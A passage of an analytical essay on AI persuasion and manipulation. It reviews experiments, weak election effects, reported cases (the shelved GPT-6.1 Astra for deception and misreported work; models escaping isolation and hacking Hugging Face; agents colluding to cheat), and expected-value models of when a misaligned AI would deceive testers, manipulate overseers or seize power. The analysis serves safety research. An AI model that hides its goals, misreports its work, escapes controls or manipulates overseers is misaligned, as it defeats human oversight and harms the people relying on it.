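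One of the two manipulative advisers had a list of established psychological tactics to draw on and the other had only a hidden aim, but they caused about the same number of bad choices. This fits the finding about Gemini's techniques and suggests that, when people trust an adviser, a hidden aim that conflicts with their interests may be enough to cause most of the harm. If the officer already relied on the delivery company's agent for advice about sites, the agent might not need the old news story about her.

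In the financial scenarios, 13% of participants with the simpler manipulative adviser and 29% of those with the tactical one mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked. Tactics may therefore make an adviser more likely to be detected without making its advice more effective, which would reduce the incentive to use them. This still needs testing, because the study had only 233 participants spread over six groups.

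The choices were also hypothetical, and people may be more careful with their own savings. On the other hand, the researchers screened out people whose health might make them vulnerable to distress, and some of them might have been easier to mislead. The experiment didn't include a human adviser with the same hidden aim, so it can't show whether AI is better than a person at misleading people.

### Looking for the effect outside experiments

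Tadepalli looked for political effects of AI persuasion in November 2026 and found almost none, though one might expect them if AI systems can beat champion debaters. Campaigns in that month's American midterms spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of it. Yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points, the opposite of what one would expect if the advertisements had produced a late swing.

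A few campaigns also used chatbots to exchange text messages with voters, which is closer to what the experiments tested. One campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10–20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. Even if everyone who replied moved by the 13 points seen in experiments, the average shift across all the targeted voters would be only about 0.2 points.

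According to Tadepalli, foreign influence operations have done no better. In OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models, none of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Many operations resorted to using ChatGPT to reply to their own posts.

Tadepalli's explanation is that experiments test "easy-mode persuasion". Participants have agreed to pay attention, may not hold their views very strongly, and trust the AI by default. Outside the laboratory, a persuader can't count on these conditions. Simon agrees that getting attention is the hard part. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading a voter costs $48–75 with a chatbot and $100 by traditional methods. The saving is useful for a campaign but falls far short of superhuman power.

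Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments. He defines persuasion broadly, including building relationships and influencing whole populations, and places current AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional.

The chatbot figures are the strongest part of this case. The election result is weaker evidence, because advertisements are not conversations and polls can miss by four points for many reasons. An effect of a fraction of a point would be undetectable with an error that size. OpenAI's first report came out in 2024, so it provides little evidence about newer models.

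Influence over a few important people would not show up in polls. AISI mentions reports of state-linked groups using AI to create false identities and get hired by Western companies. Such a scheme has to fool only a recruiter and perhaps a manager. AISI notes that these examples don't show how effective the AI was.

One test on people who didn't know they were being tested did find a large effect. Researchers in Zurich ran GPT-4o accounts on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post opinions and invite others to change them. According to Linch, the accounts were more successful than about 98% of the forum's users. When OpenAI had contractors rate arguments that the same model wrote for that kind of discussion, the arguments ranked at only about the 78th percentile.

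Some of the Reddit accounts invented backgrounds, such as being a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. Linch argues that this, though unethical, makes the experiment more realistic, because an AI trying to do serious harm would also lie. Approved experiments may therefore underestimate what a dishonest system can do. But the forum's users had asked for arguments, so the accounts didn't have to win their attention, and the result doesn't refute Tadepalli's explanation.

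His explanation is also weaker where a person has to deal with the AI. A voter can ignore a text message, but a planning officer has to read the application, and an engineer who supervises an AI agent has to read its reports. An AI system that writes these documents already has the reader's attention, which campaigns have to pay for. It may not have the reader's trust, because a planning officer knows that applicants want approval.

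### The person who decides

There is good evidence that an AI system can change the low-stakes choices of people who are willing to listen. For manipulation to benefit the system, it must also outperform an honest case by enough to offset the risk of exposure. In the depot example, approval is worth 8 more than refusal and the risk of exposure carries an expected loss of 1, so manipulation has to raise the chance of approval by more than 12.5 percentage points above what an honest case achieves.

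The larger figure, a rise of nearly 20 points in petition signing, comes from comparing a persuasive conversation with none, so honest argument may account for most of it. Sabour and colleagues compared advisers with different aims, so their result doesn't show how much manipulation adds over honest argument for the same option either. An experiment could better estimate that gain by giving two AI systems the same goal and the same facts and allowing only one to manipulate. It would also have to measure how often people detected the manipulation.

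Another large gap is the lack of evidence on expert decision-makers with much at stake. In the contests with human persuaders, AI's lead was only slightly smaller among participants who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0, which suggests that knowledge may offer only limited protection. But these participants were online volunteers discussing national policy, with nothing to lose by changing their minds. An official who could lose her job has reasons to ask a colleague, demand the original documents or wait until the next day, and a single 14-minute chat gives little opportunity to do so.

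Checking an AI's answer by questioning the AI itself may not work well. MIT Sloan describes professionals who questioned a language model's analysis and pointed out inconsistencies. The model responded with more persuasion, presenting itself as a reliable analyst, citing figures that seemed precise, and praising the professionals' assessments while defending its own conclusion. This is evidence of how a model can react to scrutiny, but it doesn't show how often an expert with outside sources would give in.

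AI systems could influence people even more through long relationships. *Risks from AI persuasion* argues that people should be hard to sway in important ways through short conversations with strangers, because throughout human evolution, anyone easily swayed would have been easy to exploit. Friends and partners probably have much more influence, because they have more time and people trust them. An AI system with only ordinary social skills might therefore have a large effect on someone who talked to it every day for years.

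*Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) treats relationship-seeking as a separate ability from persuasion and deception. In AISI's longitudinal studies, people came to seek more AI companionship while enjoying it less, and moderately relationship-seeking AI systems produced stronger attachment than those that were more or less so. Attachment is not the same as influence over decisions. An experiment is still needed that follows people who have used an assistant for months and measures how their decisions change when it begins to favour a particular choice.

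*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes what might happen if someone relied on one AI for nearly everything. The AI would present a lie in the same helpful way as its true answers, and six other sources might confirm the lie because they all drew on the same AI. The essay argues that such an AI could convince most people that a long-standing adviser was secretly working against them, but not that 1 + 1 = 3.

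Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, also thinks AI influence is within the human range today but could soon go well beyond it. Both arguments are mainly about future systems, and the experiments neither confirm nor rule them out. Politicians have always depended on biased advisers and have usually coped because they could ask someone else, but this protects them less if everyone they could ask relies on the same AI.

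## Why might manipulation matter most while people still make the decisive choices?

As long as AI systems need people to get things done, a misaligned system (one pursuing goals its developers or users did not intend) has a lot to gain from changing human decisions. People decide whether to keep training it, who may use it and when to turn it off.

The argument goes like this:

1. A misaligned system has a goal that its developers would reject if they understood it.
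2. It can't reach that goal alone, because people control its computing power, its access and its off switch.
3. Human decisions therefore make a large difference to how well it does.
4. An accurate account of its goal would turn those decisions against it, so honest persuasion is a poor option.
5. Manipulation is therefore worth more to it now than it would be later, when step 2 no longer holds.

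Step 4 is less secure than it looks, because misaligned systems can also make the mutually beneficial deals that Binder describes. A misaligned system that wants more computing power could offer valuable work in return and describe that work accurately. It could persuade people mostly through honest argument, and its only manipulation might be to leave out what else it planned to do with the computing power.

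The danger also depends on skill, since a system that is bad at manipulation may be unable to act on the incentive. The danger would be greatest while AI systems were already very good at changing people's minds and still needed to change them, so it matters a lot whether such a period happens and how long it lasts.

### The choices and who makes them

| Choice | Who makes it | What a misaligned system would want them to believe |
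|---|---|---|
| Whether to continue training, and what to reward | Research and safety staff at the developer | Its goals are already the intended ones |
| Whether to release the model | The developer's leaders, sometimes in contact with a government | It behaves the same way outside tests as in them |
| What access to give it | Engineers, security teams and customers | It needs wider permissions for an ordinary task |
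| Whether to shut it down | Whoever runs the computers | Its strange behaviour was a harmless bug |
| What the law requires | Legislators, regulators and voters | The existing safeguards are enough |

People made several of these choices in 2026. In August, OpenAI slowed the development and release of its Astra model because of the model's hacking abilities, and told the US administration it was doing so, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI has said it also paused some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after a security incident. It released GPT-6 Astra in September, first to a limited set of organisations.

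Some of these choices are becoming more formal. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward). In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a product for tracking and stopping AI workloads, on its *Safety* news page. On the law, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require developers and users to secure the systems they control, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* favours limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Each new checkpoint gives people another chance to stop a misaligned system, but also gives the system another decision to influence, especially if the developer uses AI to help write the documentation.

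AI systems already share some of this work. Other models played a significant role in supervising the training of GPT-6 Astra, a first for OpenAI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If one model supervises another's training, deceiving a person may no longer be the most direct way for the supervised model to affect that training.

### What happened to GPT-6.1 Astra

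In September 2026, human decision-makers kept a finished model off the market. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October, but researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond its instructions without checking back. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) adds that the model could fail to describe its actions accurately.

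If GPT-6.1 Astra had a goal that required contact with the public, this decision kept the model from achieving it, so the model would have had a strong incentive to influence the people running the tests. But nothing OpenAI has said suggests that the model was trying to get itself released, and a model may misreport its work simply because training rewarded it for appearing to finish.

The case supports both sides of the argument. Human choices still determine what happens to a model, but here the testers caught the deception and acted on it, at some commercial cost. How reassuring this is depends on how many deceptive models pass the same tests. Nobody can tell that from the models that fail, because a model that misled its testers more skilfully would have looked safer.

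### Some results already need no agreement

Step 2 of the argument is no longer completely true. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with some safeguards reduced. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not told them to target Hugging Face. The models didn't need to persuade anyone to give them access.

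*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a retrospective on the book of the same name, describes groups of agents at OpenAI coordinating over the summer to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. It presents this alongside the social engineering in AISI's July incident. An agent may use whatever method is available, and getting a software maintainer's approval is sometimes easier than getting a password.

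Still, people made the final decision. OpenAI paused the training and strengthened its controls, and the agents could not stop it. Step 2 therefore holds better for the largest choices, such as whether a model continues to exist, than for smaller ones, such as whether it can reach the internet.

### Persuasion as a route to takeover

Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought in December 2026, makes the strongest recent case for worrying about manipulation while people still make the decisive choices. Linch argues that superhuman manipulation is a key ability in many of the earliest and most probable routes to takeover, in which AI systems gain control that people cannot take back. Linch considers persuasion among the most important abilities to track, while many people in AI safety treat it as just one of many.

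Linch compares superhuman persuasion in this sense to being substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy, which doesn't require words that can make anyone do anything. An AI could also persuade people by changing what they expect of one another. Suppose each of ten generals would join a coup only if the other nine were going to. If an AI falsely convinced each general that the others had already agreed, all ten would join, making the claim true.

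*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that a modest advantage over humans in persuasion would be enough. An AI that cannot hold office or command troops could pick ambitious people who can, help them all, and put more effort into those who make progress. Twentieth-century dictators could order their subjects to build weapons and infrastructure, so an AI that influenced a dictator could get things built before it had robots of its own. The paper argues that the leaders of AI companies would be the first targets, because they tend to expect AI to go well, tend to think well of what they helped create, and have products that reach an enormous number of people.

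A commenter on that essay asked what such an AI would do with its power if it still couldn't run a civilisation without people. Another answered that it would convince everyone that the problem of controlling AI was solved, speed up the deployment of robots that could work without people, and then take over. In that story, the AI manipulates people so that it no longer needs them. A well-behaved AI might take the same steps, apart from the takeover, if the problem really had been solved, so people couldn't tell the two apart by watching the robots being deployed and would have to check whether the problem was in fact solved.

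The weak point is the historical evidence. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* cites Lenin and Hitler, who planned for power years before they had it, and concludes that they cannot have been merely lucky, though it concedes that most people with such ambitions fail. But the same few politicians would be famous whether skill was decisive or they were just the lucky ones among thousands of similar people. Most of them also rose only once, in one country. Someone who had risen in several very different political systems would be much better evidence of a general skill. The dictators do show how much a person at the top can do for a hidden adviser, but they are poor evidence that an adviser could reliably put someone there.

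### Which comes first

Most of the December article was written before a November 2026 METR report on how much AI was accelerating AI research. Linch now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before fully automated AI research, and leans towards seeing pausing AI as the higher priority.

The order in which superhuman persuasion and automated AI research arrive matters because it determines how long people would make decisive choices under the influence of very persuasive systems. If superhuman persuasion came five years before AI could do its own research, a misaligned system could spend those years trying to manipulate regulators, executives and voters. If automated research came first, it might produce systems with many other abilities within months. Persuasion would then be one of several abilities a misaligned system could use, and the most useful safety work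 would be on the automated research itself.

In the second case, people would still have to decide whether AI systems should run the research, which computers to assign them, and whether their results are safe enough to build on. There might be fewer such decisions, with less time for each and fewer people involved. Each of those people would then be a more valuable target for manipulation, although a system would also have less time to win their trust.

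There are good reasons to expect either persuasion or strategic planning to come first. Beth Barnes argued in *Risks from AI persuasion* in 2021 that persuasion might come years earlier because it is easier to train. A conversation lasts minutes and the listener can immediately report whether it persuaded them, whereas a plan carried out over months produces one result at the end. She calculated that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations at $20 an hour. She acknowledged that what people say just after a conversation is an imperfect signal, since it may not match what they believe or do a month later.

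A comment on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* makes the opposite argument, based on evolution. Persuading others has long helped people survive and have children, while doing mathematics mostly hasn't. Humans may therefore be close to the limit of what is possible in persuasion but far from it in mathematics. AI would then overtake people in mathematics and programming long before politics.

So far each argument has been partly right. AI became better than experts at persuading people in short text conversations, where feedback is quick, as Barnes's reasoning suggests. But it has advanced furthest in work that a computer can check, and Tadepalli treats the weak effects of AI persuasion outside the laboratory as a warning that progress on checkable tasks may not carry over well to other tasks. A long period of superhuman persuasion before AI automates research now looks less likely than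 it did in 2021. A short one is still possible, as is a period in which AI systems only match the best human persuaders but talk to far more people.

### Harm without a scheming system

Persuasive AI could make this period more dangerous even if no AI system had a goal of its own. A safe transition to more powerful AI depends on people making a series of good decisions about it, and people make worse decisions when they believe false things. Linch gives this as a separate reason for concern, and adds that AI could entrench preferences that people would have abandoned if they had thought about them properly.

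Suppose a parliament is debating whether to require safety tests for new AI models. Every member prepares with an AI assistant whose developer trained it on user ratings. Members rate answers highly when they give strong arguments for what the member already thinks and weak versions of the other side's arguments, so training has led the assistants to produce such answers. After a month of preparation, both sides are more confident and understand each other less. They pass a bad law or no law at all. An investigator would find no plot, and no assistant gained anything from the outcome.

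Barnes included assistants of this kind in the scenario she considered most central. She also worried about how people would react if they noticed. Parents who feared that a rival group's AI would mislead their children might let them use only AI that agreed with the family, and political and religious groups might do the same to their members. At the extreme, groups would no longer be able to reason together at all. She compared the result to Lysenkoism, the Soviet Union's adoption of a false theory of heredity that suited those in power and damaged the country's agriculture.

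People with ordinary motives could use the same tools. In Barnes's more pessimistic scenario, companies facing unwelcome regulation have their companion chatbots tell users that they are afraid of being modified or shut down. This could affect the vote even if the chatbots are neither afraid nor misaligned.

This kind of harm could also leave less time to prevent an AI takeover. Prevention depends on people being able to notice the problem and agree on what to do, and they may lose that ability years before any AI system seizes control. If public reasoning deteriorates, they will lose it sooner, even if AI advances no faster. People concerned about AI were making this argument by 2020, when the best-known language model was GPT-3.

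It is hard to tell how much of the deterioration is due to AI. Politicians sought flattering advice long before chatbots, and Barnes thought that earlier fears about social media had mostly been exaggerated. She suggested holding similar claims about AI to a higher standard of evidence. The effects on elections have been weak so far, which is a reason to keep that standard.

### How the early forecasts have fared

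Barnes put numbers on three kinds of persuasive AI. For each, she estimated the probability that it would be technically possible, with about $100 million of extra effort, at least a year before AI could do long-term strategic planning:

| Kind of AI | What it would have to do | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuader | Talk to someone who knows it may be lying, and have an even chance of becoming the source they trust most for the next few days | 15% |
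| Companion | Have an even chance, after some months, of forming a bond that gives it as much influence as a charismatic, opinionated partner | 30% |
| Assistant | Be so reliable on everyday matters that, with even odds, someone prefers its advice to their friends' on things they can't check, and lets it filter their information | 30% |

She called these numbers "very made-up". She also thought the whole threat was perhaps ten times smaller than the threat from more ordinary alignment failures, in which a capable system seeks power against its developers' wishes.

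That comparison concerns persuasion that causes harm separately from misalignment, such as by damaging public debate as described above. A misaligned model that misleads its developer about its goals falls under misalignment, the larger threat, so Barnes's estimate is no reason to think that manipulation by such a model is a minor concern. She said it might be just as reasonable to put it differently, and say that about a quarter of the scenarios resembling alignment failure would involve persuasion on the scale of a whole society and almost all would involve some deception.

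The event that would settle the three forecasts has not happened. Barnes used "strategic planning" to mean something like making plans across different fields over several months, as a chief executive does. The leading models of December 2026 still fall short of that, judging by Epoch AI's tests on real work. No one has run her hardest test either, in which participants know from the start that the AI may be trying to manipulate them.

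Assistants have come closest to what Barnes described. Many people now take an AI's word on questions they couldn't check themselves. The highly competent persuader still seems some way off, since the opinion shifts in experiments were modest and mostly faded within months. But Barnes pointed out that an AI wouldn't have to change someone's mind permanently if the person kept coming back for advice before the effect of the last conversation wore off. The follow-up surveys can't rule this out, because they measured what remained after one conversation.

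Her scenarios for 2026, five years ahead, were less accurate about AI in general. Even in the pessimistic one, AI assistants were significantly worse than a human personal assistant, and in the central one they were useful but obviously limited. The scenarios also had romantic chatbots and state propaganda shaping opinion on a large scale. General ability has grown faster than she imagined, while measurable persuasion outside the laboratory has grown more slowly. Some of the speculation from 2020, that persuasion tools would improve gradually and defences would improve with them, has held up better.

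### Advisers who are usually right

The most plausible way for an AI to influence an important official may be to give her very good advice. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a politician whose AI warns her about a problem with an infrastructure bill. She ignores the warning, and her state later spends $40 million on emergency repairs. The AI helps her limit the political damage. She learns to listen when it disagrees with her, and later believes it when it tells her that a long-standing adviser is working against her.

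She never behaves foolishly. The AI has a better record than any of her staff, and colleagues who rely on it get more done than those who check everything. The AI also decides which reports she reads and how to summarise them, so a reply from the accused adviser may reach her late or weakened. If she asks for the opposing evidence, the AI can select the least convincing part. The essay assumes systems far beyond today's, able to outperform people at any remote job and speed up AI research a hundredfold.

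Present AI systems can already mislead officials by accident. One commenter mentions a decision by police in the English West Midlands to keep Israeli fans away from a football match. The evidence for the decision included a previous visit by the team that an AI had invented. The police chief apologised for the error. Nobody had manipulated the police, but the case shows that an official body can act on a false AI claim that a routine check would have exposed.

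Another commenter on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* was unconvinced, arguing that technical advisers have always had their own agendas and exaggerated the threats they work on, and that democracies have survived them. The commenter expected AI advisers to cause similar problems unless events became too complicated for officials to follow even with help from rival advisers. The commenter also thought AI developers would be unlikely to let their models speak freely about the biggest questions, such as whether AI is misaligned.

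The essay replies that a human adviser has to compete with other advisers, and the politician still does most of the thinking about whom to believe. An AI that acts as assistant, researcher and gatekeeper for the whole government would also take over much of that thinking. The commenter accepted that officials would be strongly tempted to rely on such a system, but said they would be deferring to its competence and that this had little to do with its ability to persuade.

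Each description fits a different stage of the story. The politician trusts the AI because it gave her good advice and she could see the results, so it earned her trust without bypassing her reasoning. The AI then deceives her by lying about her adviser, and the lie works because she has stopped checking. An AI that isn't especially good at arguing could do this. A developer that tested only how well a model argues with strangers would therefore miss the danger, and would learn more by checking whether the model is honest with people who already trust it.

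### The case that people would cope

There are two good reasons to think manipulation in this period will mostly fail. First, the systems that most need human agreement are also the weakest, so people should often catch them. Second, people are hard to persuade when they don't trust the source. Barnes notes that the CIA's MKUltra programme tried to develop extreme methods of manipulation without much success, and that only about 5% of Americans changed the party they leaned towards between 2011 and 2017, despite all the money spent on persuading them.

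A misaligned system can have an incentive to hide its goal even if it will probably be caught. Suppose the system values being released at 10 and being shelved at 0. If it reveals its goal during testing, it has a 10% chance of release, so honesty has an expected value of 1. Hiding the goal is better if it works more than 10% of the time, because the developer would probably have shelved an honest system too. If hiding works 20% of the time, the developer catches four attempts in five, but hiding still has an expected value of 2. Developers could change this calculation by treating an admitted problem much more leniently than a concealed one.

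Repeated attempts also help the manipulator. If an agent has only a 2% chance of deceiving each of 50 software maintainers, and the attempts are independent, it has about a 64% chance of deceiving at least one. The attempts would rarely be independent, though, because a maintainer who spots a fake identity can warn the others, and a developer or tester can stop the agent, as AISI did in July. People talk to one another and change their habits, which is the main objection that *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* sets out to answer. It replies that an AI can fail for years, as Lenin did, and wait for a crisis. That answer works better for an AI that nobody has identified than for one whose developer can switch it off after the first failure.

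The counterargument is therefore strong for an unfamiliar AI that asks for something unusual, but much weaker for a trusted assistant that leaves something out, because the person sees nothing suspicious and has no reason to warn anyone. GPT-6.1 Astra's inaccurate accounts of its own work are closer to this second kind of problem. A tester needs a separate record of the work to discover that a model has misreported it, and many users will have only the model's report.

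## What becomes of the incentive once AI systems can act without people?

An AI system that can achieve its goals without anyone's agreement has less reason to manipulate people or to obey them. Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* (2022) describes how the same training could lead a model to try to please people at first and later to seize power from them.

### From pleasing people to overruling them

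Cotra imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex to do scientific research. Alex learns by trial and reward on many kinds of tasks, and much of the reward depends on people's judgments. Magma punishes lies whenever its staff notice them, but the staff are sometimes wrong, so telling the truth doesn't always earn the most reward. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, for example, Alex would have earned more reward by hiding what it knew about the solar system. A model that understood its trainers well would get the most reward by always looking safe and helpful while occasionally manipulating them. Cotra calls this playing the training game.

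She doesn't think this manipulation would be catastrophic in itself, since students, advertisers and politicians do similar things all the time. The danger comes after Magma puts a huge number of copies of Alex to work. The copies speed up research, including research on better chips and on Alex itself. Magma's staff soon understand as little of what is happening as someone from 1700 would of a sped-up film of the next three centuries. They can judge Alex only by rough signs, such as whether profits are rising.

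Under human control, Alex can't always get the maximum reward, because training works only if better results earn more than worse ones. If Alex controlled its own reward, it could keep it at the maximum. Once a takeover is likely enough to succeed, attempting one has a higher expected reward than continuing to please people. Cotra expects much the same result even if Alex has learned to want something other than reward, because it could pursue most other goals more freely if nobody could retrain it.

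Cotra's argument assumes that AI companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that this kind of training is enough to produce models that can advance science by themselves and could defeat humanity if they tried, and that the companies work hard on everyday safety but take only the most obvious precautions against a takeover. She finds the second assumption plausible and adopts the other two as a starting point for discussion, not as predictions. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 didn't entirely fit these assumptions, since it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and paused some of its training, though the pause lasted only two weeks.

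One objection is that Alex might sincerely want to help people. Cotra replies that straightforward helpfulness would sometimes lose reward, so training would push even a benevolent Alex to play the training game. It would then behave exactly like a model with some other goal, so there would be no particular reason to expect training to produce a benevolent model.

Another objection is that Alex might have moral limits, as most people do. Cotra answers that Alex would be more like a population under the near-absolute control of a group that doesn't share its values, and people in that position wouldn't need to be psychopaths to revolt. This reply is weaker because it assumes that Alex's values already conflict with its developers' values, which is part of what the objection disputes.

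Training may also find honest strategies more easily than dishonest ones. Cotra thinks it would be risky to count on this, because training powerful enough to produce a great scientist would have to miss a strategy that earns more reward. However, according to Clark, the researcher Alexander Turner has argued that trained models may not pursue reward at all. Mythos 5's persistence with the software maintainer also looked more like habit than a plan to maximise anything. Cotra's argument depends on models planning towards some long-term goal, and there is less evidence that they do this than that they occasionally manipulate people.

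### When taking beats asking

The depot example shows how the incentive could change even if what the agent wants stays the same. Making an honest case to the planning officer is worth 5.2 to the agent, and manipulating her is worth 6.6. Suppose the agent gets control of some construction robots and could try to build the depot without her approval. Trying subtracts 1 from the value of the outcome. Success has probability *q* and is worth 10. If the attempt fails, the company keeps its old depot, which is worth 2. The attempt is therefore worth 10*q* + 2(1 − *q*) − 1, or 8*q* + 1.

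If the attempt has a 50% chance of success, it is worth 5, and the agent does better by manipulating the officer. At 70% the two options are worth the same. At 90% the attempt is worth 8.2, so the agent uses the robots instead of hinting to the officer about the newspapers.

Someone who measured only how often the agent manipulated people would think it had improved, but the officer would disagree because she has lost her say over the depot. Using the empty warehouse also ended the manipulation, but it took nothing away from her because the warehouse needed no planning permission. A fall in manipulation could mean that a system has become more honest, that it has found a harmless alternative, or that people's agreement no longer affects what it does.

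Manipulation can also continue after acting alone becomes the better plan, because people may still be able to interfere. Suppose the robots have a 75% chance of finishing the depot, and the chance rises to 85% if the agent tells the officer that they are only surveying the site. The lie adds 0.8 to the value of the attempt, so it is worth telling if the expected loss from telling it is, say, 0.3. It stops being worthwhile only when the robots would succeed at least 97% of the time anyway. Until then, the agent still has a reason to deceive her, but the purpose is now to keep her from interfering rather than to get her approval.

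The same thing happens in Cotra's story. Alex keeps looking safe while it gathers power, and attempts a takeover only when it expects to win. If Magma catches an early attempt and punishes it, Alex may learn to wait for a better chance. The most dangerous deception could therefore come shortly before a system stops needing to deceive anyone, when its developer has seen no bad behaviour for some time.

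### What makes seizing power worthwhile

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes this comparison more generally in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), which compares an AI system's best plan for taking over with its best plan without a takeover. The system's choice depends on how likely the takeover is to succeed and on four attitudes: how satisfied it would be without taking over, how much it would value success, how much it objects to what a takeover would require, and how much it would mind failing. The framework also covers smaller bids for power, including manipulation.

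In a later essay, Carlsmith applies it to an employee who could try to steal $10 million from her company, with about an even chance of succeeding. She would have to lie and then live abroad under a false name. Wanting the money isn't enough to make the theft rational, because she may like her present life, dislike lying or fear prison.

Each of these attitudes changes how good the depot agent's chances must be before it does best to act without the officer:

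| Change to the example | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| Original figures | 70% |
| The noise-barrier deal makes an honest approach worth 7.6 | 82.5% |
| The company scraps the agent if it fails, so failure is worth −8 | 87% |
| The agent objects to building without permission, which adds 2 to the cost | 95% |
| Success is worth 20, because the agent could then build elsewhere too | 31% |
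| The officer learns to ignore the hints | 52.5% |

In the bottom row, the officer becomes immune to manipulation and nothing else changes. The agent then acts without her sooner, because its best alternative is now to make an honest case, which is worth only 5.2. Protecting people from manipulation does more good when it is also hard for the system to act without them.

Carlsmith argues that the classic case for expecting a takeover assumes that AI systems could take over very easily and in many different ways. A system in that position would face little risk of failing and could choose a route that avoided whatever it objected to, so even a slight preference for being in charge would be enough to motivate a takeover. If a takeover is difficult, or possible only by lying to people or hacking data centres, the system's other attitudes matter much more, as does the condition of whatever it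 would win. Someone might like to rule a flourishing kingdom, but not the wasteland left by the war needed to conquer it.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a similar choice, using the probability that people will shut a system down and how much the system would lose by confronting them. It draws on a theorem of Turner's, which implies that in many settings the best policy for almost any randomly chosen goal avoids shutdown. But developers don't choose goals at random. Carlsmith repeats the researcher Ben Garfinkel's point that most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, yet this is no reason to expect a particular car to fail. It is an open question whether developers can select an AI system's goals as reliably as engineers arrange car parts.

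If AI systems ran the data centres, the power grid and much of the police, people would have less leverage over them. A takeover would be more likely to succeed, and people would find it harder to punish a failed attempt. Carlsmith uses the term "global vulnerability" for conditions in which people stay in power only because AI systems choose not to seek it or because active efforts to restrain them succeed. He thinks these conditions would be much harder to avoid than a single all-powerful system. How much AI systems would manipulate people under these conditions would depend on what people still controlled and what the AI systems wanted.

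### If AI systems have taken over

After a takeover, most human decisions would no longer affect the AI systems in charge, so the systems would gain little by influencing those decisions. But they might still need people to run power stations and make spare parts. Clark calculates what a system would gain by removing people as the disadvantage of leaving them able to override it, minus the value of everything they supply.

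Suppose a system loses 3 units of value to the risk that people will override it, and would lose 5 units without their labour. It would be 2 units worse off without people, so it would do better to keep them working, and perhaps to keep them from realising who was in charge. If robots later took over most of the work, so that losing human labour would take away only 1 unit, the system would gain 2 units by removing people. It would then lose its reason to manipulate them and one of its reasons to keep them alive.

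This dependence protects humanity as a whole much better than it protects the people who can shut a system down. A system could lock a few hundred operators out of their control room and lose almost nothing it needed. A takeover by several rival systems might also leave people some influence, because each system could want human allies against the others. Each system would then have a reason to win people over, whether by honest persuasion or by manipulation.

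### If people keep legal authority

AI could do most of the work while people still made the laws. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement, and called on countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers are open about risks and incidents; independent experts can check their work; and AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

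Others expect people to keep this authority even if AI systems grow rich. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses legal entities for AI agents, called A-corps. It considers the objection that these could end up controlling much of the economy, but argues that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

That authority would be valuable, so the people who hold it would be worth manipulating. The planning officer's approval of one depot is worth 8 more to the agent than her refusal. If she instead approved a rule covering 100 such sites, the difference would be 800. If the expected loss from exposure stayed at 1, manipulation would be worthwhile if it raised her chance of approving by more than an eighth of a percentage point, compared with 12.5 points before. If that loss also grew a hundredfold, the threshold would return to 12.5 points. So as each human decision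 covers more, the penalties for interfering with it have to grow to remain as strong a deterrent.

Clark argues that truly caring about human welfare would stop an AI system from destroying humanity but not from manipulating the few people who can overrule it. Suppose 1,000 officials and engineers hold that power on behalf of 8 billion people, and the system gives everyone's welfare equal weight. Even if manipulating the 1,000 destroyed all of their welfare, the total would fall by only one part in 8 million. Manipulating them would still increase the total if freedom from their interference let the system add more than that.

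The result depends on what the system counts as welfare. If living under officials whom an AI secretly controls is bad for everyone they govern, the harm grows with the population, and manipulation may no longer be worthwhile. If the system treats respect for people's autonomy as an absolute rule, the numbers don't matter. Every real system also makes mistakes, and if a system recognises this, its own goals give it a reason to leave its overseers' judgment intact.

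It may be hard to tell from outside whether an AI system has manipulated its overseers, because they would rarely overrule it whether they had been manipulated or trusted it for good reasons. Clark's test is to ask what would change if the overseers always had an accurate view of the system's conduct. If the system's best strategy would work just as well, the system has earned their trust, and if the strategy would work less well, the system has been benefiting from a distorted view. The test fails once the work is too complex for the overseers to evaluate, because they then can't give any system informed trust.

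The ability to step in is therefore only part of Burnham's guardrail. If officials can switch off an AI system but learn about its behaviour only from its own reports, the system can prevent them from using that power.

### If AI systems aim at human satisfaction

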